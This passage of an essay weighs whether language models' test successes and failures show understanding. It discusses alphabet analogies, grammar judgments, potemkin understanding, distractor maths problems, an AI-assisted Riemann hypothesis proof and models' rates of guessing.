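Models sometimes fail a test because it requires more than the ability it is meant to measure. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested models on whether "Every child has studied" is better English than "Every child have studied". They asked some models to choose between the sentences by replying 1 or 2. They also checked which sentence the models gave the higher probability. The second method often produced better results, which suggests that answering a question about grammar takes more than knowing the grammar.

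A model may also have too little computation to work with, which is why a chain of thought often helps. Huginn-0125, an experimental model, can repeat an internal processing step as many times as researchers allow. Researchers gave it a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in jars and has to buy larger jars because the ____ were too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars" for the blank, and after more it favoured "glow sticks".

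Other processes inside a model can also disrupt a method it has learned. Researchers trained small networks on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2. The networks learned a general method, but answers they had memorised earlier kept interfering with it until further training removed them.

The other form of bias Millière and Rathkopf describe is "mechanistic chauvinism", which is dismissing a method because people don't use it, however well it works. This bias could affect how people judge Claude 3.5 Haiku, which added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with a memorised last digit. Millière and Rathkopf would ask whether the method works for new sums rather than whether schools teach it. However, they deny that a giant table of memorised sums would amount to competence at addition.

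An opponent could say that people are the only undisputed example of minds that use language, so we have no other standard to judge machines by. Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to start from human abilities, but they object to including human details in the definition of an ability. If adding meant adding with neurons, no experiment could show that a computer adds.

### Nested sentences

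Their main example of an unfair test uses sentences such as "The dogs that the farmer behind the gates feeds are noisy". A reader has to match "feeds" with the farmer and "are" with the dogs, despite the nouns in between. In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported that people did better than language models on difficult sentences of this type.

Andrew Lampinen, who also led the study of syllogisms and card puzzles, noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback before the test, while the models had seen only the test sentences. He gave the models a few examples first, to match the people's preparation. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than any in the human experiment.

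The examples probably showed the models what sort of answer the researchers wanted, since a handful of examples is unlikely to teach anyone English agreement from scratch. Even if they did teach the skill, the people had training as well, so the new comparison was at least more equal than the old one. Lampinen's result removes Lakretz's reason for thinking that models handle nested clauses worse than people do, though it doesn't show that models handle them in the same way.

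### Letter puzzles in a shuffled alphabet

A dispute about analogies has lasted longer. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, puzzles such as "If a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become?" Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter moves on by one. GPT-3 did better on average than 57 undergraduates on most types of puzzle.

The ordinary alphabet appeared countless times in GPT-3's training data, so Damian Hodel and Jevin West's *Response* (2023) tested the model on letter puzzles that used a shuffled alphabet. GPT-3 did badly. One stretch of the shuffled alphabet runs k w b f z t, and a later stretch runs q a h v g m. A solver who is shown q a h v changing to q a h m has to change k w b f in the same way. The letter m is two places after v, and t is two places after f, so the answer is k w b t.

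Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, gave people and GPT models analogy problems in a range of alphabets, from the ordinary one to versions with twenty letters moved, and some made of symbols. Overall, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well whatever the alphabet, while the models got worse when the alphabet changed and worse again with symbols. Melanie Mitchell told a scientific meeting that reliably "doing the right thing in a new situation" is the core of understanding (Science News, *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding*). By that standard these models failed, much as Mazur's students did on the light bulbs.

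Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the puzzles also require counting places in a list, which models were known to do badly. They let GPT-4 write and run code. Without being told to, it used the code to look up the positions of letters. It solved 40 of 60 puzzles with neighbouring letters and 30 of 60 with a gap of two, about as well as people, who had clearly outperformed it when it had no code.

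Some of GPT-4's mistakes support this explanation. In ten of the puzzles, it had to extend a sequence by skipping a letter. It got nine wrong because it assumed there was no letter to skip and didn't use code to measure the gap. It measured the gap in the other puzzle and got it right.

But Webb and colleagues changed more than GPT-4's ability to count. They told it to give only its answer when it couldn't use code, but when it could, it usually wrote out its reasoning at length, which may have helped by itself. Lewis and Mitchell had also found that GPT-4 correctly named the next letter in each shuffled alphabet at least 99% of the time, so it could do most of the counting that the simplest puzzles need.

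In a follow-up, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell found failures that counting does not obviously explain. They used grids of numbers with one cell missing. GPT-4 solved 81% when the empty cell was at the bottom right, its usual place in such puzzles, but only 48% when it could be anywhere. People scored 72% and 77% respectively. GPT-4 could say where the empty cell was, so it had not misread the grid. But people were not always much better than the models. On the hardest letter puzzles, which combined three complications, people got 26% right and GPT-4 got 20%.

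These models are now outdated. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, tested five newer ones on 1,200 shuffled-alphabet puzzles each. The table compares their results with the earlier models' results.

| Who solved the puzzles | Neighbouring letters | Gap of two |
|---|---|---|
| People | not given | 51.5% |
| GPT-4 with code | 67% | 50% |
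| GPT-5.4, at high effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

Four of the five models beat the human score for the wider gap, so an unfamiliar alphabet is no longer a general weakness of language models. However, Long and colleagues used only one alphabet, and similar puzzles have been public since 2023, so some models may have seen them in training. The averages also hide large differences. Qwen3.8-27B repaired a faulty sequence with a gap of two only 3% of the time. GLM-5.3's score halved when the gap widened, and GPT-5.4's success is no reason to excuse that failure, because each model has to be judged on its own results.

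### When the uneven standard favours machines

The linguist Evelina Leivada and her colleagues think excuses like Webb's have gone too far. Their exchange with Hu's group began with *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2023), which tested whether models could tell if each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct. The models did little better than chance, tended to say yes, and often changed their answers when asked again. People did better, and the researchers attributed people's mistakes to performance factors such as fatigue, distraction and limited memory.

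Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, objected that the question tested understanding of the term "grammatically correct" as well as knowledge of grammar. They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the relevant piece of grammar, and checked which of the two the model assigned the higher probability. The models were right nearly every time, except on heavily nested sentences, where people had also done badly, with 47.1% correct.

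Hu and colleagues also questioned the excuses made for people. Some of the supposed errors followed a pattern, whereas tired people would be expected to make more scattered mistakes. Some participants rejected sentences that used "themselves" for one person, while others accepted them all. 43% of responses accepted sentences such as "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the original study counted as wrong. It seems more likely that English speakers disagree about what is acceptable, and that the study marked some of them wrong for it.

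In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) accused Hu's group of a double standard of its own. People had judged one sentence at a time, while the models were now choosing between two. No human had done the new task, and fewer than half of the sentences came from the original study. They also argued that if probability reveals a knowledge of grammar, a probability cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off they could find was right only 58% to 60% of the time, about the same as the models' original scores.

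The cut-off is a harsh test, for a mathematical reason. Researchers measure how improbable a sentence is by its surprisal, which adds up over the words:

*S* = −log *p*₁ − log *p*₂ − … − log *p*ₙ

Here *p*₁ is the probability the model gives to the first word, *p*₂ the probability it gives to the second after seeing the first, and so on. If each word in a correct twelve-word sentence has a probability of one in ten, the sentence's surprisal is 12, using logarithms to base 10. An incorrect four-word sentence might have three words with the same probability and one faulty word with a probability of one in a thousand. Its surprisal is 3 + 3 = 6. The faulty word's low probability reflects the error, but any cut-off that rejects the short sentence will also reject the long one. Comparing two sentences of the same length avoids this problem.

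Leivada and colleagues have a stronger case when they say that people and models should do the same task. Hu's group had done one such test, giving the models exactly the question people had seen. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people, and two older models stayed near chance. But Leivada and colleagues found a problem in the marking. The models were supposed to reply C for correct or N for incorrect. Hu's group had marked the reply "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as right, though a person would almost certainly not get credit for the same answer.

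Later work supports Hu's view that asking a model about grammar can fail to reveal its grammatical knowledge. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) reports that Song and colleagues used both methods on the same pairs of sentences in 2025 and found that models trained for chat still had grammatical knowledge that they did not express in conversation. Leivada could fairly reply that failing to use this knowledge when asked is a real shortcoming, since people who know English can usually say whether a sentence sounds right.

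Both groups have since argued about comprehension. In 2024 Leivada's group tested people and models on puzzles such as "Flavia and Jack avoided Mary and Franck was avoided by Lucy and Flavia," followed by the question "Did Franck avoid anyone?" The expected answer is no. People got about 90% right and beat all the models. Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, repeated the test with 120 people. Those who could reread the statements while answering got 85.2% right, and those who could not got 73.0%. GPT-5 got everything right.

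Rakshit and colleagues consider the version without rereading closer to ordinary comprehension, and note that GPT-4 beat people on it. But the models had access to the full text, so the comparison is hardly species-fair. When people could reread, they still beat every model from the 2024 study, as Leivada's group had claimed. Better models have since made that claim outdated.

The marking was at fault here too. Rakshit and colleagues asked new participants to check 840 of the models' longer answers. In 245 cases, at least four-fifths of those who checked the answer disagreed with the original mark. In 191 of these, the answer had been marked wrong and they thought it was right. Each side has now found errors in the other's marking. The same project tested people on seven types of sentence that critics had used to show that models misjudge grammar, and people disagreed with the critics' answers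 on six. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the exception as "The doctor the nurse the clinic had hired met Jack". People correctly rejected this sentence, which lacks a verb for what the nurse did to the doctor.

Leivada's group has also tested newer models. In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) compared 25 models with 313 people in four languages. In one item, Paul will get €50 if he mows the lawn, and nobody has mowed it. The question is whether Paul got €50. Logically he might have, perhaps for cooking dinner, but people usually take the offer to mean that he gets paid only if he mows. Some models followed the logic perfectly and ignored this implication. Morosi and colleagues conclude that models process the logic of such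 sentences accurately but do not yet reason like people.

That is a fair conclusion about resemblance to people, but it is weaker evidence about understanding. Psychologists mark people down in the four-card puzzle for not following the logic of "if", while here a model loses marks for following it. Still, someone who never grasped what an offer implies would misunderstand much of conversation, so the failure matters if the subject is how people use language.

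### What makes an excuse legitimate

Suppose someone insisted that Benny understood decimals perfectly, and explained his mistakes by the layout of the worksheets, then by tiredness, then by nerves in front of the interviewer. Any of these explanations might be true, but if every wrong answer gets a new excuse, no answer could show that Benny was confused. Defenders of a language model have even more excuses available, since they can blame the wording of the question or a lack of examples, tools or time to think.

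An excuse for a failure is legitimate if someone can identify the obstacle independently of the failure, and if removing the obstacle restores the performance. For example, a short-sighted woman may be unable to read a page. An optician can measure her eyesight without asking her to read a book, and with glasses she reads normally. But the remedy must not do the task for her. If a friend reads the page aloud, her answers about it don't show whether she can read.

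Lampinen's excuse for the models passes this test. The procedure plainly gave people help that the models did not get, and the models did well once they had similar help. Webb's excuse is weaker, although it has some support. Other evidence had shown that models count badly, and GPT-4 wrote its own code and used it only to find positions, so the code did not solve the analogies. But because GPT-4 also started to reason in writing, the experiment shows that something had hindered it, not that the problem was counting. Even with code, GPT-4 failed all twenty puzzles that required repairing a sequence, although sixteen of its answers fitted another rule that would also explain the example.

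GPT-4's failure on the number grids has no such excuse so far. Models that learn by continuing text may plausibly be bad at filling gaps in the middle, but the failure counts against GPT-4 until someone shows that this was the obstacle and that GPT-4 solves the grids without it. Millière and Rathkopf suggest looking inside a model to see whether the failure comes from the parts that produce its successes or from something else. This would help to identify an obstacle, but researchers would still have to remove it and test the model again.

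We should hold the excuses we make for people to the same standard. If fatigue explains why people accept bad sentences, rested readers should reject them. Limited memory excuses some of the mistakes people made on Rakshit's puzzles, because those who could reread the statements scored 12 percentage points higher. But Mazur's later classes improved when he changed his teaching, so many of his earlier students had probably lacked the understanding itself, not just the time or calm to use it.

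## Why a correct answer can show more in a person than in a machine

Critics who accept that a model's failures can be excused may still object to crediting its successes. A student who answers an exam question with the textbook open shows less than one who gives the same answer from memory. If training leaves a language model with something like an open textbook, its correct answers are weaker evidence of understanding than a person's. This is the most serious reply to the parity argument because it accepts that similar evidence deserves similar verdicts (step 4) but denies that the evidence is similar.

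### What a pass is worth

Suppose 200 people take a test, and half of them understand the subject. Of the 100 who understand it, 90 pass, while 10 of the others pass by luck or by cramming. Since 90 of the 100 people who pass understand the subject, learning that someone passed should raise the probability that they understand it from 0.5 to 0.9.

Now suppose 200 language models take the same test. Again 100 of them understand the subject, and 90% of those pass. But 60% of the others pass too, because their training text contained many similar questions. Of the 150 models that pass, 90 understand the subject, so a pass raises the probability that a model understands it only from 0.5 to 0.6.

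These numbers are invented, but the rule behind them, Bayes' theorem, is general:

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of those who understand ÷ pass rate of those who don't)

A pass multiplies the odds of understanding by 9 (0.9/0.1) for people and by 1.5 (0.9/0.6) for models. Both groups start at even odds, and those who understand are equally likely to pass in either group, so the example has no built-in bias against machines. The groups differ only in how often their members pass without understanding, which we can call the false-pass rate.

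A better test can remove the difference. Suppose the 150 models that passed then get a fresh question, unlike anything in their training text. If 90% of the models that understand answer it correctly, but only 10% of the others do, 81 models that understand and 6 that don't will remain. The probability that a passing model understands rises from 0.6 to about 0.93. The question has to be fresh because if memorised text helped 60% of the others to pass, 36 of them would remain and the probability would be only about 0.69.

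A failure is also weaker evidence of a lack of understanding for these models than for these people. Of the 100 people who fail the original test, 10% understand the subject, compared with 20% of the 50 models that fail. A critic who discounts a model's passes because the test is easy to pass without understanding should therefore also discount its failures a little.

### Ways to pass without understanding

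The 60% figure is invented, but Mitchell (2023), in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, gives several reasons to suspect that real models often passed tests without understanding. GPT-4 did much better on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, than on later ones, which suggests that it had seen the earlier problems. A business-school professor gave ChatGPT an A+ for its answer to an exam question, but when Mitchell asked about the same concept in different words, its answer was incoherent.

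Other systems had relied on shortcuts. One classified photographs of skin tumours accurately, partly by detecting rulers, which appeared more often in photographs of malignant tumours. Another did well on a reasoning test by favouring answers containing the word "not", which were more often correct.

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s, answered sums by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer, because he had been watching for small movements people made as he reached the right number. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) introduces a conversation in which Mitchell uses the story of such a horse as a warning and recommends testing AI with methods developed for babies and animals.

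People can also pass by memorising, as Feynman's Brazilian students did. The false-pass rate therefore depends on both the test and who takes it, and can be high for people and low for machines. But Mitchell points out that ordinary examinations rely on candidates not having memorised vast amounts of text related to the questions, which is a safe assumption for most people but not for a language model.

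### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) turn this suspicion into a formal argument in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. The title refers to Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

For a concept such as the haiku, a poem with three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, let *X* be the set of all texts relevant to the concept, including possible definitions and examples. An interpretation *f* gives each text in *X* the value 1 if the text is valid under *f* and 0 if it isn't. One interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that people might have, and *F*ₗ is the set that language models might have.

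People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so examiners don't need to test them on everything. A set of keystone questions, *S*, is a smallest possible set for which the following holds:

if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

A person who gets the keystone questions right must have the whole concept right. A simplified example has only three texts to judge.

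| Interpretation | The definition "5, 7 and 5 syllables" | A 5-7-5 poem | A 5-8-5 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A person who thinks the middle line has eight syllables | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A model that gives the right definition but accepts both poems | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If people had only the interpretations in the first two rows, the definition alone would be a keystone, because anyone who judged it correctly would also judge the poems correctly. The model in the last row judges the definition correctly but accepts a poem with an extra syllable. It has potemkin understanding because it passes the keystone but has the concept wrong.

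Mancoridis and colleagues show that keystones are valid tests for models if *F*ₗ = *F*ₕ. It is enough, though, for every interpretation in *F*ₗ to be in *F*ₕ, so that models can misunderstand only in ways that people can. A model that passes the keystone then has an interpretation in *F*ₕ that agrees with *f*\* on every question in *S*, and by the definition of a keystone that interpretation must be *f*\*. If models can misunderstand in other ways, this reasoning fails. A keystone's false-pass rate is zero for people but unknown for models.

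Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models do misunderstand in other ways, using seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Each model defined a concept, then judged whether examples fitted it, wrote an example and edited others. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then produced words that didn't rhyme when asked to use the scheme, but correctly said they didn't rhyme when asked about them.

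The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, the "potemkin rate" was 0.55 for judging examples, 0.40 for writing them and 0.40 for editing them. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for the judging task, which used yes-or-no questions, so that random guessing would score 1. The 0.55 therefore means the models misjudged a little over a quarter of the examples.

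Mancoridis and colleagues also checked whether models were consistent, by asking each to write examples and non-examples of a concept and later to classify them. The average incoherence score was 0.22, again doubled, so models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. GPT-4o scored 0.64, while o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, scored 0.03. In a further test, models wrote their own questions about a concept, answered them and marked the answers. This gave a rate of 0.62, which they call a lower bound because a model may miss its own mistakes. But the models also had to add a subtle error to correct answers, so a model that was bad at planting errors could seem not to understand the concept.

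No people took these tests. Mancoridis and colleagues say that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, but they base this on their own reading of selected examples. Some of the tasks look hard for people too. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by being the only one to change strategy. One task was to invent a game whose equilibrium has a player choosing between two actions with specified probabilities, and sometimes no payoff could appear twice. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every task that involved inventing a game, but plenty of students who can define a Nash equilibrium might also struggle.

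The psychology questions had a different problem. Models had to say whether posts from an internet forum displayed biases such as "naive cynicism", and the correct answer was the one given by at least two of three psychologists. Claude 3.5 misjudged about 31% of these posts, although it made no errors when writing or editing examples of the same biases. It may have understood the biases less well than its own examples suggested, or the posts may have been open to more than one reading.

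### Whether definitions are keystones for people

If Feynman's Brazilian candidate had been a machine, Mancoridis and colleagues would say that he had potemkin understanding of diamagnetism. But he was a person, so his interpretation belongs to *F*ₕ, and the definition of diamagnetism was therefore never a keystone. Treating it as one repeats the mistake Benny's school made when it took a score of 80% as proof that a pupil had mastered a skill.

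These cases leave the formal result intact, since it covers only what follows if a set of questions is a keystone, but they show that we can't assume a definition is one. Mancoridis and colleagues partly accept this, saying that we might not trust a student who can state the quadratic formula until we have seen the student use it a few times. So they tried longer keystones, which required a model to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept, and found that models that passed did only modestly better afterwards. But they counted a model as understanding a concept only if it then answered ten more questions correctly. A model with a 90% chance of getting each one right would get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

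The sets *F*ₕ and *F*ₗ also leave out how common each misunderstanding is. Even one person's bizarre idea of a haiku belongs to *F*ₕ and could invalidate a keystone that works for everyone else. The definition of understanding is just as strict. It requires *f* to agree with *f*\* about every text in *X*, so a poet who miscounts the syllables in a line even once would not count as understanding haikus.

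A better question is how often people who can define a concept misapply it, and how often models do. Mancoridis and colleagues measured this only for models. Researchers could measure it for people by testing students who had just learned the definitions on the same 32 concepts. If the students misjudged a quarter of the examples, the models' failures would look ordinary, but if they misjudged one in fifty, a correct definition would show much more in a student than in those models. Many of the people who went wrong about McDermott's circuits could state the principle they were breaking, which counts against the claim, repeated in *Agentic Large Language Models*, that no human who could give the definition would fail in the same way.

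### Uneven abilities

Mitchell has since made a more general case in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review. People who have one skill often have similar ones. Someone who can solve difficult equations can almost certainly add fractions, so an examiner can infer a person's wider ability from a few questions. Mitchell argues that this inference fails for AI systems because their abilities are "jagged". They have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but can still fail at primary-school problems. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

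*Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of the reversal curse, in which a model that can name a celebrity's parent often can't name the celebrity when given the parent. To a person, both questions seem to be about the same fact. People also find some associations easier in one direction. For example, most can say which letter comes after Q faster than which comes before it. But they can usually work out the harder direction with a little effort.

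Human understanding can be uneven too. Some of Mazur's students could solve the circuit equations but gave wrong answers about the light bulbs. Mitchell could reply that their mistakes followed a familiar pattern, so an experienced teacher could predict and test for them, whereas nobody can yet reliably predict where models will fail.

If abilities are jagged, however, failures are also less informative, because each result is mainly evidence of ability on that kind of problem. A critic who says that a model's olympiad medal is little evidence of its skill at arithmetic can't then treat a mistake in arithmetic as proof that the model lacks the ability the medal seemed to show.

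It is also unclear how jagged the newest models are. *The Carwash Test, Part II*, a blog post from May 2026, reports that most systems still failed a simple question about an everyday situation. *Historical run · GPT vs Opus · May 2026* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and two Claude Opus models on 94 short problems, including altered riddles and questions that depended on physical common sense. Every run got 92 or 93 right, and each problem was solved in at least one run. Both are small personal projects, and people who collect trick questions tend to keep the ones that models get wrong, so neither project shows how often models fail in ordinary use.

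### Five small kiwis

One of Mitchell's examples is a word problem from researchers at Apple. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double the number he picked on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have? The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

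In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school maths problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. When they added a detail to each problem that sounded relevant but wasn't, language models' accuracy fell sharply.

| Model | Without the extra detail | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
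| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Showing some models eight worked versions of the same problem that left out the extra detail didn't help. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating steps from their training text, where the numbers in a problem are usually needed, instead of reasoning about the problem. One of o1-preview's mistakes fits this conclusion well. The problem gave the current prices of some school supplies, mentioned that prices were 10% lower last year, and asked how much Liam should pay now. He should pay $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

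The researchers didn't give these problems to people. Pupils made a similar mistake when they worked out a captain's age from the numbers of sheep and goats, so we can't assume that everyone would ignore the small kiwis. The nearest comparison, *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (2024), tested a milder change, altering only the numbers in problems about exponential growth. The models' accuracy fell significantly but people's did not, and 82.1% of people's errors were slips in calculation. In the Apple study, changing names and numbers hardly affected GPT-4o. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops for other models would not be statistically significant under a test that some critics prefer.

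*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) questions whether the extra details were really irrelevant. Apple had not released its problems, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write new ones and tested GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on them. At first, accuracy fell much as it had in the original study. The researchers then had GPT-5.5 filter out problems with extra details that a reasonable solver might take into account, such as a note that three of a basketball player's shots were actually worth two points instead of three. This left 117 of the 945 problems. On these, accuracy fell by at most two percentage points, and no drop was statistically distinguishable from zero.

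Even GPT-4o, a model from the original study, did well on the filtered problems, so the earlier result may be largely due to ambiguous wording. But the filter was also a language model, GPT-5.5. If the same details confuse it and the other models, it would have removed exactly the problems that exposed their weakness. It rejected one problem because a price from last month might still be valid, although a careful shopper would ignore that price. This worry is less serious because the drop was still negligible when a second model did the filtering and kept 36% of the problems instead of 12%. A panel of people would be better at judging which problems would confuse a human reader.

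Other studies from 2026 suggest that the weakness has shrunk but not disappeared. Golsefid (2026) started from the same 100 school problems and tested four models in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*. Irrelevant context caused a collapse in only one of them, GPT-4o-mini. But when a question rested on an impossible premise, all four tended to calculate an answer instead of objecting, much as the French pupils did. *GSM-Noise*, by Zhang, Huang and colleagues, reports that models often fail to ignore irrelevant details when a question is messy.

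Harder problems produce larger differences between models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) distorted the text of competition problems in 13 ways. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6. Some freely downloadable models scored zero on certain distortions. The distortions test a model's ability to read scrambled text as well as its mathematical ability, so a failure doesn't always mean that the model can't do the mathematics.

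Even when irrelevant details cause a model to make mistakes, those mistakes don't show that its correct answers were superficial. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, examined the internal workings of Llama 3.3 70B as it solved school problems. In one, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18. The model first dropped details such as the ducks, then chose which operations to use, filled in the numbers and calculated the answer. Irrelevant details mainly disrupted the choice of operations. When Qu and Gomes strengthened some of the components involved in that choice, the model solved 51% of the problems it had been getting wrong.

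The model therefore had a general method for such problems, but a distracting detail could mislead it. This weakness is closer to failing to use a grasp of the subject than to lacking one. The newest models' success with irrelevant details also counts in their favour, because Apple's researchers designed the test to catch systems that only imitate familiar solutions. It is weaker evidence than it would have been in 2024, because the kiwi problem has become famous and is no longer a fresh question.

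### A proof that nobody could have memorised

The Riemann hypothesis is the hardest case for anyone who thinks that memorised text explains what models can do. It concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum

*ζ*(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers for which the sum itself has no finite value. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann suggested that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only at points whose real part is ½. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains why this matters. It gives the best possible control over how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

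On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that he compiled all 175,187 files and confirmed that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written program checked the nearly 1.5 million definitions and results that the theorems depend on. Neither program found an error.

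Nobody knew the answer, so Claude could not have memorised it or picked it up from a questioner's cues, as Clever Hans did. If a proof requires even 100 choices between ten plausible steps, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible routes, far too many for Claude to have searched by trying steps at random and keeping those that Lean accepted. Something had to pick out the promising routes. When a mathematician does this with an unsolved problem, we take it as excellent evidence that she understands the area, and the open-textbook objection gives no reason to treat Claude differently.

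Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge, a number theorist, guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". If Alpöge supplied the decisive ideas, the proof is weaker evidence of Claude's understanding than if he only encouraged it to continue. As with GeneGPT and its databases, we have to decide whether we are judging the model alone or the whole system, which here includes Alpöge.

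The proof is also very hard for people to follow. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge released no paper explaining it. He first said a paper would run to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that he was joking and that the real length was about 60,000. Rubinstein used Claude and two other AI systems to write a guide, which had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It reduces the hypothesis to one central inequality, and the inequality to thirteen statements that the guide does not prove. A shorter version of the Lean proof, with 76,000 lines, appeared on 25 November and also passed Rubinstein's checks.

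Explaining is one of the signs of understanding, so it would count against Claude if it couldn't explain its own proof. The length of the published code isn't evidence that it can't, since Alpöge chose to release it in that form and said most of it was probably unnecessary. We would learn more from an oral examination like Turing's. An examiner could remove one of the proof's assumptions and ask which step fails first, or plant a false step and see whether Claude finds it. She could also ask for the main idea in two pages, then see whether other mathematicians can use it to prove something new.

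Two months earlier, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, accepted that AI can now solve major problems. But they said that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. Peter Scholze, who won the medal in 2018, says in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding.

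A proxy is something people measure because it usually accompanies what they want. Someone who solved a famous problem by hand normally had to develop ideas that others could learn, so a solution was a good proxy for new understanding among mathematicians. A machine-checked proof can arrive before anyone has learned those ideas. Mathematicians now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but most of them are like the person who has heard from a reliable source that the moon causes the tides. The probability example makes the same point, which here applies to a whole profession. This is a good reason not to treat a solved problem as proof that people understand more. The mathematicians' lack of understanding is only weak evidence of how much Claude understands, because a proof can baffle its readers whether or not its author understood it.

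### Guessing

Claude also had help that mathematicians usually lack in telling a proof from a hunch, because Lean would have rejected any mistaken step. Most questions have no such checker, so it matters whether a model can recognise what it doesn't know.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Among the questions a model did not answer correctly, the firm calculates how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the firm reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

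Suppose two models have learned the answers to the same 50 out of 100 questions. The first answers 59% of the other questions wrongly and declines the rest. It gives 50 right answers and about 30 wrong ones, so an answer from it has a 63% chance of being right. The second answers only 4% of the other questions wrongly and declines the rest. It gives 50 right answers and two wrong ones, so an answer from it has a 96% chance of being right. Although both models have learned the same facts, an answer is good evidence of knowledge only when it comes from the second.

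People are fairly good at judging which facts they know, since they are much less overconfident about facts than about how devices such as zips work. A person who names a capital city without hesitating probably knows it, but we can't safely assume the same of a model that guesses most of the time. However, a high rate of guessing doesn't prove that a model can't tell what it knows. A student who loses no marks for wrong answers should guess, and a model may guess because its training rewarded guessing. Researchers could check by telling the model that a wrong answer will score lower than a blank.

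These rates concern isolated facts, so they don't measure understanding of a subject. But they show that discounting every machine's answers by the same amount can be misleading, because a discount that suited GPT-6.2 Astra would be far too large for Gemini 4 Argon.

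## What follows for people and for machines

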